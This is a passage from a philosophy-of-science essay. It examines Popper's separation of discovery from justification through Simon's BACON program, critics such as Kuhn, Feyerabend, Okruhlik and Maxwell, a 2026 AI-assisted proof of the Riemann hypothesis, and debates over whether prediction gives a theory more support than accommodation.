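Simon also wanted to know whether people search in a similar way. He and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers represented. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), they report that four people found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their heuristics resembled BACON's, and records of their reasoning helped explain why some succeeded and others failed. This supports Simon's claim that some ways of searching are better than others, at least once someone has selected the two relevant variables.

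A later version, BACON.4, could also introduce quantities that were not in the data. This bears on Hempel's argument that a rule for rearranging measurements would never produce a new theoretical term. In one run, the data described pairs of blocks that a stretched spring pulls together. Block A's acceleration was 1.2 times block B's and 0.8 times block C's, so the program assigned the number 1.2 to B and 0.8 to C. If these numbers belong to the blocks themselves, B's acceleration should be 0.8/1.2, or 0.667, times C's, and the data showed this ratio. The numbers are the blocks' masses in units of A's mass.

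Hempel's argument therefore needs a qualification, because a simple program can introduce a new term and use it successfully. But Alai points out that BACON.4 has no theory of what mass is or how it is related to anything else. He compares this to explaining why opium makes people sleep by saying that it has the power to do so. The comparison is a little unfair, since the masses can be used to predict the behaviour of new pairs of blocks. He is right, however, that the program can calculate atomic weights without any concept of atoms; interpreting those numbers as the weights of atoms took speculation like Dalton's.

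### What the programmers supplied

A follower of Popper can reply that people had done the hard part before BACON started. Langley and Zytkow acknowledge that users give the program its variables and suggest values for them. They also consider it weak at designing experiments and at finding the limits within which a law holds. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that such a program cannot decide which data are relevant or what form of law to look for.

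Some of the data also fitted the law too closely. The first version of BACON worked on three invented planets that fitted it exactly, as its authors admitted. The table that Simon and colleagues published for BACON.4 has real planets, with periods in days. In those units D³/P² is 7.500 millionths for every planet except the earth, which gives 7.496 because its distance is 1 by definition. Their distance for Venus is slightly less accurate than Kepler's. Somebody had probably used the law to calculate the distances from the periods. Kepler's figures would have worked as well, as the table above shows, so this weakens the demonstration more than the method.

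Kepler himself worked very differently. He believed that God had arranged the universe by geometry. In 1595 he had the idea of fitting the planets' orbits around the five regular solids, such as the cube, and he later compared the orbits with musical intervals. By his own account, he thought of the third law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a calculation, and returned to it on 15 May, after seventeen years of work on Brahe's observations. Heeffer concludes that Kepler took proportions from mathematics and compared them with the data, the reverse of what BACON does. Kepler never explained how he arrived at this proportion, so the conclusion is plausible but unproven. If it is right, metaphysical speculation led Kepler to the law, as Popper allowed.

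This damages Simon's claim to have explained Kepler's discovery, but does less damage to his claim about norms, because a method's efficiency does not depend on whether Kepler used it. Heeffer, though a critic of BACON, also believes that science proceeds by a rational search, which can go well or badly. When Kepler looked for the law of refraction, which describes how light bends as it enters water, he drew a diagram and tried eleven ratios between its lines. None stayed constant as the angle of the light changed. Heeffer shows that the diagram contained a suitable ratio, now called the sine law, and argues that Kepler had the right method but chose the wrong lines.

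Gillies also complained that BACON only found laws that people already knew. He contrasted it with GOLEM, a program that in 1991 found new rules for predicting part of a protein's structure from the sequence of its components. The rules failed in about a fifth of cases, and Alai doubts that they count as laws, but they were useful to chemists who would otherwise have needed slow and expensive measurements.

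### Patterns that fail

The other Popperian reply is that whatever a program proposes still has to face tests. Popper (1953), in *The Problem of Induction*, wrote that a theory is "never inferred, in any sense, from the empirical evidence". The three invented planets show why the data could not establish the law. Their distances were 1, 4 and 9, and their periods 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer found another formula that fits them exactly:

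P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 0.6

At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and this formula gives 69. For Mercury, the formula gives a year of about minus nine days. One more planet is enough to rule it out, but other formulas would still fit the data, as with the falling ball. BACON arrived at Kepler's law rather than one of these because its programmers gave it rules that lead to products and ratios.

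A pattern can fit the early data and pass two tests without being a law. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, roughly follow the formula 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time. The formula, known as the Titius–Bode law, gave 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and in 1781 William Herschel found Uranus at 19.2. It also gave 2.8 for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, where astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres in 1801. Le Verrier and Adams both used the formula for a first guess at Neptune's distance, but it gives 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1.

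Kepler's third law is not exactly true either. According to Newton's theory, D³/P² also depends slightly on the planet's mass, so for Jupiter it is about one part in a thousand higher than for a planet of negligible mass. BACON would still have found the law, and its three rules could not have revealed the error.

### Norms without guarantees

David Miller, a philosopher who worked with Popper, takes the Popperian reply further in *Machine Guessing*. He argues that rules for producing conjectures are themselves conjectures, and that logic only helps to eliminate bad guesses. BACON partly fits this description. Each new column amounts to a guess that some combination of D and P is constant, and the planetary data refute D/P and D²/P before D³/P² survives. But the way D/P fails, by falling as D rises, determines which combination the program tries next, so its guesses are not blind. Popper's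 logic of testing covers the refutations, and Simon added an account of how one refutation can lead to the next guess.

Miller is right that nobody can prove such rules will work in a new field. That does not mean that all of them are equally good, or that philosophers have nothing to say about them. Popper regarded his own rules of method as proposals and defended them by their results. Simon could defend his heuristics in the same way, with the advantage that people can count how often the heuristics succeed.

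Jonathan Stokes and colleagues report such a count in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They trained a neural network on molecules labelled by whether they stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, used it to rank several thousand other compounds, and then tested some of these in the laboratory. Of the 99 compounds ranked highest, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only 2 of the 63 ranked lowest. The ranking can help chemists choose which compounds to test, but it does not justify prescribing any of them, since nearly half of the highest-ranked compounds failed.

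Popper's general claim that invention is not open to logical analysis is therefore false. Simon described a procedure that produces hypotheses, at least where the variables are given, and showed how to compare it with others. Popper could save his claim by reserving the word "logical" for deduction, but then he would be saying very little about discovery. His more important claims survive, and Simon accepted them. No method guarantees a true theory, and a theory from a good method has to pass the same tests as one from a dream. Simon left open how scientists arrive at the variables, so his work does less to weaken Popper's appeal to intuition on that question.

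### Machine discovery by late 2026

Popper's followers have tried to account for programs that now do far more than fit formulas to columns of numbers. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, argue that machine learning is better understood as trial and error, like biological evolution, than as induction. Reichenbach's denial that there are rules for building a "discovery machine" is harder to defend. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI system, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying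 that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A machine can evidently do much of the creative work on a famous problem. Reichenbach was right only in the narrower sense that nobody has rules that guarantee success on the next one.

The proof also shows how completely justification can be separated from discovery in mathematics. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks. The check does not depend on whether a person or a machine thought of the steps, and once a proof has passed it, the theorem is settled. An empirical law cannot be settled this way. A computer can verify that D³/P² is nearly constant for six planets, or that a prediction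 follows from a theory, but only observation can show whether the next planet agrees.

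## The view that discovery and justification cannot be kept apart

Simon agreed with Popper that a theory produced by a good method still has to pass its tests. From the 1960s onwards, other philosophers attacked the separation of discovery from justification. They argued that nobody can judge whether a theory is justified without drawing on history, psychology or metaphysics, which Popper had assigned to discovery.

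The critics rejected different claims, because philosophers use the distinction between discovery and justification to mean several things. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, lists seven versions that the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene found in the literature in 1987. In one, scientists first discover a theory and then justify it. In another, historians and psychologists study discovery, while philosophers study justification.

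Hoyningen-Huene (2006), in *Context of discovery versus context of justification and Thomas Kuhn*, proposed a "lean" version of the distinction that he believed nobody had attacked. It separates describing what happened in science from evaluating what scientists claimed. Sturm and Gigerenzer draw the same distinction when they ask how someone came to accept a claim and whether it is justified.

Many philosophers claimed that history is irrelevant to the second question, and concluded that they could evaluate science without studying its past. The lean version does not include this stronger claim, so an objection may refute these philosophers without refuting the lean version.

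In *Genres of justification*, Schickore finds the lean version convincing in the abstract but unworkable in practice. Scientists justify the same result differently in a conference report, a research article and a textbook, so a philosopher has to decide which text to evaluate. This is a good reason for philosophers to work with historians, as Schickore recommends. But the two questions are still different, because a philosopher who has chosen a text still has to judge its argument.

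### Kuhn on choosing between theories

In July 1965 the American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn compared his views with Popper's at a colloquium in London, with Popper in the chair. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) published his paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Kuhn agreed with Popper that no rules lead from facts to correct theories, but disagreed about how often scientists test their theories.

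Most research, which Kuhn called *normal science*, consists of solving puzzles with a theory that everyone in the field accepts. A chemist may guess that an unknown sample contains a rare-earth salt, and test the guess. If she is wrong, her colleagues blame her rather than chemical theory. Scientists test the accepted theory itself only occasionally, usually when it is in crisis or has a serious rival.

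Kuhn used astrology to show the difference. Popper considered it unscientific because astrologers made their predictions too vague to refute. Kuhn replied that many of their predictions had failed. Astrologers blamed the failures on inaccurate tables of the planets and on clients who did not know exactly when they were born, but doctors and weather forecasters make similar excuses. An astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements or adjust the model, whereas an astrologer could do nothing useful with a failure because it had too many possible causes. Kuhn concluded that astrology was a craft without puzzles, and would not have been a science even if the stars did control human lives.

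Kuhn's argument against the distinction between discovery and justification begins with Popper's admission that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory. Kuhn complained that Popper had put nothing in place of conclusive disproof. This is unfair, because Popper proposed rules of method to guide scientists in deciding when to give up a theory. But scientists need judgement to apply those rules, and Kuhn wanted to know what guides that judgement.

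He answered that scientists share certain values. In a 1977 essay he listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who share these values can still make different choices, because they can weigh them differently. Sixteenth-century astronomers, for example, could choose between Ptolemy's system, in which the earth stands still, and Nicolaus Copernicus's, in which it circles the sun. The two predicted the planets' positions about equally well. Ptolemy's was consistent with the accepted physics, and Copernicus's gave a simpler explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

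Suppose two astronomers give Ptolemy 5 points for accuracy, 8 for consistency and 3 for simplicity, and Copernicus 5, 3 and 7. One counts the three values equally and prefers Ptolemy by 16 to 15. The other counts simplicity double and prefers Copernicus by 22 to 19. Neither has made a mistake. Kuhn argued that to explain such choices we need to know what the astronomers' profession values and how each astronomer came to weigh those values.

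The lean distinction survives Kuhn's argument. Even if a psychologist finds that the second astronomer's schooling gave him a passion for simplicity, we can still ask whether simplicity is a good reason to accept a theory. But the argument does count against philosophers who expected logic and observation to settle every choice.

Kuhn (1962) had gone further in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, writing that in such choices "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". Taken literally, this would destroy the lean distinction, since asking whether a choice was justified would mean asking whether the community made it. But a community can agree and be wrong, as chemists were when they believed benzene came in two forms.

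According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn denied that scientists decide by following rules, which seemed to philosophers to imply that science is irrational. Kuhn rejected that reading. Aufrecht finds that he opposed separating logic from values and philosophy from history, but accepted the difference between how people think and whether their conclusions are justified.

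### Galileo and the rules of testing

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher who had studied with Popper, argued in *Against Method* (1975) that science would have stalled if scientists had obeyed the rules of testing. His main example was Galileo's defence of Copernicus in the early seventeenth century.

Opponents of Copernicus pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at the tower's foot. If the earth turns, the ground in northern Italy moves east at more than 300 metres a second. A stone takes about three seconds to fall from a 50-metre tower, so it seems the stone should land about a kilometre west of the tower. Mars was another difficulty. By Galileo's reckoning, it should look sixty times as large at its nearest as at its farthest, but to the naked eye it looks only four or five times as large.

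Galileo kept the Copernican theory and rejected other assumptions. He argued that the stone shares the tower's motion and keeps it while falling, and that the naked eye misjudges the size of bright planets, an error the telescope corrects. Feyerabend objected that nobody in 1610 had an adequate theory of the telescope, and that observers in Bologna who tried Galileo's instrument could not make out the moons of Jupiter. He thought Galileo had used one doubtful idea to support another and won people over by persuasion. Feyerabend concluded that a promising idea sometimes survives only because scientists ignore the standards of justification.

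Galileo's case was better than this suggests. In 1610 he saw through the telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon. Venus could not do so in Ptolemy's system, where it always stays between the earth and the sun. The observation refuted that system in the way Popper wanted, though it did not rule out Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth. Galileo's assumption about falling bodies was also independently testable, as Popper's rule requires. In 1640 the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi tested it on a moving galley at Marseille, and balls dropped from the top of the mast landed at its foot.

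Feyerabend is still right about anyone who would enforce the rules at once. Gassendi's test came almost a century after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and a strict judge would have dismissed the theory long before then. Popper did not want such strictness, and in his reply to Kuhn he said that science needs some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Galileo could therefore reasonably work on the theory in 1610, though this does not settle whether he was entitled to declare it true.

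Feyerabend himself relies on the lean distinction when he describes what Galileo did and then judges that it was good for science. His example refutes only philosophers who set rules of testing without asking how those rules would have affected the best science of the past.

### What it takes to discover the electron

In *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, Arabatzis (2006) objects to separating discovery from justification because of how we use the word "discover". We say that J. J. Thomson discovered the electron, but not that chemists discovered phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning bodies, because phlogiston does not exist. If discovering something includes establishing that it exists, then justification is part of discovery.

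In 1897 Thomson, an English physicist, was studying cathode rays, which a high voltage produces in a nearly empty glass tube. He sent them between charged plates and through a magnetic field. Suppose the rays consist of particles with mass m, charge e and speed v. In simplified form, he reasoned as follows:

1. The electric field E pushes each particle with a force eE, and the magnetic field B pushes it the other way with a force evB. If the beam runs straight, the forces are equal, so v = E/B.
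2. Without the magnetic field, plates of length L bend the beam through a small angle θ = eEL/(mv²).
3. Together, these equations give m/e = B²L/(Eθ), and Thomson could measure everything on the right.

This method gave him mass-to-charge ratios between 1.1 and 1.5, in units of 10⁻⁷ grams per unit of charge, compared with about 1,000 for a charged hydrogen atom. According to Popular Science's *Pursuing the electrical fluid*, changing the gas in the tube or the metal of the cathode made no difference, which suggested that the same particle is present in all matter. A year earlier, Pieter Zeeman had found that a magnetic field widens the lines in the spectrum of sodium. From this widening, Lorentz's theory implied a similar ratio for the charges that emit the light.

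Physicists used these measurements both to learn what the electron was like and to justify believing in it, so they developed the idea while testing it. Duerr and Mills (2023), in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, report Kuhn's similar point that discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. Several astronomers saw Uranus before Anders Lexell identified it as a planet, and William Herschel, whom most books credit with the discovery, first took it for a comet.

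These cases refute the version of the distinction in which discovery ends before justification starts, but few philosophers now defend that version. Aufrecht objects that Arabatzis has otherwise changed the subject, since the philosophers he criticises usually used "discovery" to mean thinking of an idea, not establishing it. Arabatzis grants that we can distinguish how someone arrived at a hypothesis from its final justification. Someone who says "Thomson discovered the electron" both describes an event and endorses its result, but we can still ask separately what led Thomson to the idea of a particle and whether his measurements supported it.

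Friedrich Steinle raises a harder problem by arguing that we can separate a claim's validity from its origin only while we take its concepts for granted. His example, which Aufrecht also discusses, is the work of the French chemist Charles Dufay. In the 1730s Dufay found that rubbed glass and rubbed resin have opposite effects on a charged piece of gold leaf, one repelling it and the other attracting it, and he concluded that there are two electricities. Before he formed this concept, nobody could have stated the evidence in those terms.

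This view seems too strong. A student can learn what the two electricities are and repeat the experiment without knowing how Dufay came to think of them. But to judge whether his concepts were the best way to sort the effects, she would have to compare them with alternatives, which somebody must first have thought of.

### The theories nobody proposed

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, grants for the sake of argument that scientists test theories with perfect fairness. Okruhlik argues that they still compare each theory only with rivals that somebody has worked out. If the same prejudice shaped all the competing theories, the one that scientists accept will contain it too.

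Her examples include research on why women supposedly have less spatial ability than men. Some scientists thought that the two halves of women's brains are more specialised than men's, others thought that they are less specialised, and both groups thought that this difference interferes with spatial thinking. The two theories contradict each other, but both assume that the cause is biological.

Suppose researchers want to explain why the women at one college score lower than the men on a spatial test. They have thought of a gene, a hormone and a difference in the brain, and consider the three equally likely. Nobody has suggested that the men have had more practice. The researchers then obtain new evidence. The second column of this table gives invented figures for how probable each theory makes it, and the last two columns are calculated with Bayes' theorem.

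| Theory | Probability of the evidence | Probability of the theory, if researchers consider only the first three | Probability of the theory, if they consider all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.01 | 10% | 1% |
| Hormone | 0.02 | 20% | 2% |
| Brain | 0.07 | 70% | 7% |
| Practice | 0.90 | – | 90% |

The researchers weigh the evidence correctly but still favour a theory that would probably have lost to the missing rival.

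Popper's formula for severity has the same weakness, because it compares what the theory predicts with what scientists would otherwise expect. If the researchers estimate that expectation by averaging over their three theories, they get 0.033, and the brain theory scores about 0.35. If they include the fourth theory, the average rises to 0.25 and the score falls to −0.56, so the same result counts against the brain theory.

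Popper could reply that all three theories made the evidence improbable, which should have warned the researchers that something was wrong. He would be right in this example, but a false theory can also fit the evidence well. Scientists may also fail to collect the evidence that would expose a shared assumption. Okruhlik describes an experiment in which the primatologist Clarence Ray Carpenter removed the dominant males from a group of rhesus monkeys to find out whether those males kept order. He did not remove other monkeys for comparison, so he could not tell whether losing other members would have disturbed the group as much.

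*Biology and Society* (1998), a book review in the journal *Dialogue*, objects that scientists regarded many of Okruhlik's examples as speculative even at the time. It adds that scientists revise theories when they run into problems, so she needs evidence that such corrections fail. Her account of fertilisation suggests that these corrections can be slow. Photographs from 1895 show projections on a sea urchin's egg reaching towards the sperm, but biologists largely ignored this for decades and went on describing the egg as passive. They did eventually develop a rival account, but nothing in the rules of testing ensured that they would do so sooner.

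Okruhlik does not want to abolish the distinction between discovery and justification. She proposes including people with different points of view among scientists, because a shared bias usually becomes visible only when someone proposes a rival theory. Popper similarly hoped that others would criticise our theories if we did not, but Okruhlik adds that it matters who those critics are.

Her argument seriously weakens the claim that philosophers may ignore history. How much confidence a winning theory deserves depends partly on which rivals it beat, and we can learn that only from the history of the subject. The argument does not affect the lean distinction, since the practice theory would be equally true or false whoever proposed it.

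### Why physicists want unified theories

Physicists also ignore some rival theories that anyone can think of. Maxwell (2017), in *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment*, gives two examples. In one, Newton's theory holds until the first second of the year 2100, when gravity starts to weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. In the other, Newton's theory holds except that 1,000-ton gold spheres repel one another in a certain small region of empty space. Both rivals are falsifiable and have passed every test that Newton's theory has passed.

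Such theories can even do better than the original. Newton's theory gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Someone could add an exception for Mercury and an unrelated truth, such as a law about how copper expands when heated. The patched theory would keep all of Newton's successes, get Mercury right and pass new tests on copper. The copper law also makes the theory more testable, which satisfies Popper's rule about added assumptions. By the standards of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* the patched theory is better, yet no physicist would consider it. Maxwell also gives a real, less absurd example from 1890, when Maurice Lévy combined two changes to Newton's law and got the right orbit for Mercury, but not even Lévy took the result seriously.

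In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper added that a new theory should start from a "simple, new, and powerful, unifying idea". This requirement excludes the patched theories. But Maxwell argues that if physicists always reject disunified theories, however well they do in tests, they are assuming that the universe is unified. No observation could refute that assumption, so it is metaphysical in Popper's sense, and it helps determine which theories scientists accept.

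Popper could say that the demand for unity is only advice about where to look for theories, which would keep the metaphysics in the context of discovery. Maxwell answers that nothing would then rule out the patched theories once someone had proposed them.

A better reply is that the demand for unity is a rule, not a claim about the universe. Popper treated causality this way in 1934. He excluded the principle that every event has a cause from science as metaphysical, and adopted a rule that scientists should never stop looking for laws. Maxwell compares this to a rule that physicists must reject every theory that does not posit atoms. If they kept to it even when field theories did far better in tests, they would be assuming that the world consists of atoms, even if they called it only a rule.

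The comparison is fair only if physicists would never give up the demand for unity. Popper could say that they would drop it if unified theories kept failing. Until then, they have a good reason to test unified theories first, since a single failure anywhere counts against the whole theory. This reply defends the order in which physicists test theories, but it does not explain why engineers planning a satellite for 2100 should rely on Newton's law rather than the version that changes that year. Both have passed the same tests, so the preference has to come from something other than tests.

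Maxwell wants scientists to state their assumptions about unity openly and arrange them in levels. At the top is the modest assumption that we can learn enough about our surroundings to live. Lower down is the assumption that a unified theory covers all physical phenomena, and below that are specific pictures of the world, such as particles, fields or strings. He thinks scientists should look for errors mainly at the lower levels, where the assumptions are most specific and have often been wrong.

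Maxwell supports the assumption of unity with the history of physics. Newton brought falling bodies and planets under the same laws, and nineteenth-century physicists did the same for electricity, magnetism and light. But Maxwell concedes that this record fits equally well with a universe that is unified only until 2090. He rules out that possibility with a more general assumption, that we can improve our methods as we learn, and he admits that his arguments for it are weak. So he makes a good case that physicists assume unity, but a much weaker one that they are right to do so.

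His objection does not affect the lean distinction, because it concerns only how scientists evaluate theories. It counts against Popper's view that metaphysics may inspire a theory but has no part in judging it. Popper could still use falsifiability to sort statements and call the assumption of unity metaphysical, but he would have to add that scientists use at least one metaphysical idea when they decide which theories to accept, and that they should criticise that idea as they do the theories.

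## Whether a theory's origin affects how well evidence supports it

Kuhn and Maxwell argued that scientists need more than logic and observation to choose a theory. A narrower question is whether the way someone arrived at a theory changes how much a particular fact supports it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a theory *accommodates* a fact if its author designed it to fit the fact, and *predicts* the fact if it fits without having been designed to. A theory can therefore predict something people already knew. If discovery has no bearing on justification, a fact should support a theory equally whether the theory accommodates or predicts it.

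Many scientists and philosophers have thought otherwise. Whewell held that a theory that predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance, and so had to be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. Patrick Maher, in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Peirce and Kuhn among those who gave less weight to facts known in advance.

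Maher's list also includes Popper, who otherwise left the origins of theories to psychologists. Popper wrote that confirmations should count only if they result from "risky predictions", where we would have expected something else without the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) takes this to require that nobody knew the predicted fact when the theorist constructed the theory.

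Popper's formula for severity leads to the same conclusion. Astronomers had known since 1859 about the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein's theory of gravitation, general relativity, explained it in 1915. If the background knowledge b already includes Mercury's orbit, the probability of the evidence is 1 with or without the theory, so the severity is 0/2, or zero. Adler's theory gets the same score for explaining all behaviour. Yet physicists regard Mercury's orbit as some of the best evidence for general relativity.

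### Logical and historical accounts

Alan Musgrave, a philosopher who had worked with Popper, classified the possible answers in *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974). On a *logical* account, only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. *Historical* accounts also consider what people knew, and Musgrave distinguished three:

- On the *temporal* account, a fact supports a theory only if nobody knew it when someone proposed the theory.
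- On the *heuristic* account, which Elie Zahar put forward in 1973, the fact may be old, but the theorist must not have used it to build the theory.
- On the *touchstone* account, which Musgrave preferred, the fact must not also follow from the theory's best rival.

The table applies these accounts to general relativity. Its last column concerns the slow wobble of the earth's axis, which astronomers had known about since antiquity and Newton had already explained.

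| Account | Does Mercury's orbit support the theory? | Does the bending of light? | Does the earth's wobble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal | No | Yes | No |
| Heuristic | Yes, if Einstein did not use it | Yes | Yes, if Einstein did not use it |
| Touchstone | Yes | Yes | No |

The temporal account makes support depend on accidents of timing. On this account, if astronomers had first noticed the extra turning of Mercury's orbit in 1916, it would count fully in favour of general relativity, although the orbit and the theory would be the same. Worrall (2006) adds in *Theory-Confirmation and History* that an old fact can test a new theory. Nothing guaranteed that Einstein's equations would give the right figure for Mercury.

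Worrall also rejects the touchstone account. In 1900 the earth's wobble supported Newton's theory. Once general relativity explained the wobble equally well, each theory became the other's touchstone. On this account, the wobble then stopped supporting Newton's theory, though neither had changed. Worrall holds that the wobble supports both theories and so gives no reason to prefer either. The touchstone account fails to distinguish support for a theory from support for it over a rival.

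Musgrave objected that the heuristic account makes a theory's support vary from person to person. Suppose two physicists arrive at the same equations, but only one used Mercury's orbit to construct them. The orbit would then support the theory only as proposed by the physicist who had not used it.

The heuristic account also has counterexamples, including one from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics. A teacher calculates from her students' test scores that their average is 1121. She built this claim entirely from the scores, yet no further test could support it better.

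### Adjustable theories

Zahar's rule was still aimed at a real fault. In the nineteenth century, Philip Gosse held that God had created the rocks with the fossils already in them. A creationist who adopts this idea can make creationism fit any fossil by saying that God chose to put that shape in that rock. Hardly anyone thinks this fit means that fossils support creationism.

Worrall explains the difference by separating a general theory from its specific versions. If someone already believes that God created the world in 4004 BC, the fossils are an excellent reason to believe that God made those shapes too, but they are no reason to believe in the 4004 BC creation in the first place. Worrall calls this support *conditional* because it depends on accepting the general theory for some other reason. The teacher's case raises no problem because nobody doubts her general assumption that a class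 has an average score.

Respectable science uses data in the same way. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so physicists have to measure it. When this light passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright bands on a screen. If the slits are a distance d apart, the screen is a distance D away and the first band is a distance X from the central one, the wavelength is

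λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

With slits half a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, the spacing X between bright fringes is about 1.18 millimetres, so the wavelength λ is about 0.00059 millimetres. This measurement gives someone who accepts the wave theory good reason to accept that wavelength. It does not show that light is a wave, because a different spacing would have led to a different wavelength. But the theory with this wavelength also predicts a definite pattern for light passing through a single slit. The observed pattern could have been different, so finding the predicted one supports the wave theory itself. Gosse's version of creationism makes no further predictions of this kind.

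### An example with ten readings

Bayes' theorem shows how much an adjustable setting reduces the support a theory gets from a result it matches. Suppose an instrument can give any whole-number reading from 1 to 10. A fixed theory implies that the reading will be 7. A flexible theory has a setting that can match any of the ten readings, and before the measurement all ten settings are equally plausible. Each theory starts with a probability of 10 per cent. There is an 80 per cent chance that both are wrong, in which case every reading is equally likely. The instrument then reads 7.

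| Theory | Probability before | Probability of a reading of 7 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10% | 1 | 53% |
| Flexible, set at 7 | 1% | 1 | 5% |
| Flexible, with any other setting | 9% | 0 | 0% |
| Both wrong | 80% | 0.1 | 42% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the total of those products, 19 per cent. The fixed theory's probability rises from 10 to 53 per cent, while that of the flexible theory as a whole falls from 10 to 5. The flexible theory set at 7 gains by the same factor as the fixed theory, since both imply the reading, but it started at only 1 per cent because the flexible theory's probability was divided among ten settings. Colin Howson, a defender of Bayesian methods, used an argument of this kind to show that predictions only seem to have a special power to support a theory.

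The calculation uses no facts about the theories' inventors. If the inventor of the fixed theory had seen the reading first, the theory would still have no setting to adjust. If the inventor of the flexible theory had guessed the setting 7 the day before the reading, it would still be one of ten equally plausible settings. A good reason for choosing 7 would make a difference, whether the inventor chose it before or after seeing the reading. The economist John Maynard Keynes made this point in 1921. He thought prediction seems to have an advantage because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other ground for it.

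A flexible theory can regain probability from a later measurement. Suppose that the fixed theory and the flexible theory, with its setting at 7, both imply a reading of 3 on a second instrument. If that instrument does read 3, the probability of the flexible theory rises from 5 to 8 per cent, that of the fixed theory rises to 85, and the probability that both are wrong falls to 7. The first measurement only determined the flexible theory's setting, but the second supported the theory, as the single-slit result supported the wave theory.

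The example assumes that nobody knows the reading in advance. Once people know it, its probability is 1, and Bayes' theorem leaves the probability of every theory unchanged. Popper's formula had the same difficulty with Mercury. Howson proposes asking how probable the evidence would be for someone who knew everything except that evidence. Worrall thinks this is very hard to make precise, and Mercury shows why. Someone who did not know about the extra turning of its orbit could hardly know why astronomers had spent decades looking for a planet near the sun. Still, the proposal is clear enough for many comparisons, and it makes dates irrelevant to the calculation.

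### When the origin is a clue

In the ten-reading example, we know exactly how flexible each theory is. Maher described a case where we don't. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the irregular sequence of heads and tails, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 prove correct. Almost everybody would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰, so she probably has some reliable method, even if we cannot imagine what it is.

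Here a theory's origin is evidence, in the way that Ward required. The 99 successes establish that this person's method of prediction is connected to the truth. But the origin matters only because we cannot examine the method directly. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The predictor's advantage then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it.

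Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, apply similar reasoning to ordinary research. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every data point fits the errors as well as the law and will probably predict new points badly, a problem called *overfitting*. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data.

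If we can see both theories, we can check for overfitting ourselves. One way uses a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 and that *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994) introduced to many philosophers. To estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data, we take the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting curve gives to the existing data, then subtract the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line, with two parameters, gets a logarithm of −12, and a wavier curve, with six, gets −10. The wavier curve fits better, but its score is −16 and the line's is −14, so we should expect the line to predict better, whichever of them Penny proposed.

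If we cannot see the theories, Penny's successful prediction is a sign that she did not overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the scientist's method does not guard against overfitting. They do not say how often people have to judge theories without seeing them. Non-specialists usually do, since they rely on reports of theories they cannot assess.

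Accommodation can also give more reason to trust a theory than prediction does. Dellsén points out that nobody can have doctored data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist, so old data are more trustworthy in this respect. The physicist Steven Weinberg raised a similar worry in a passage that Mayo quotes in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*. Einstein predicted the bending of light without knowing the result, but the astronomers who measured it knew what he had predicted. Neither consideration always outweighs the other, so knowing only that a theory predicted a fact does not settle how much to trust the theory.

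### Mendeleev's missing elements

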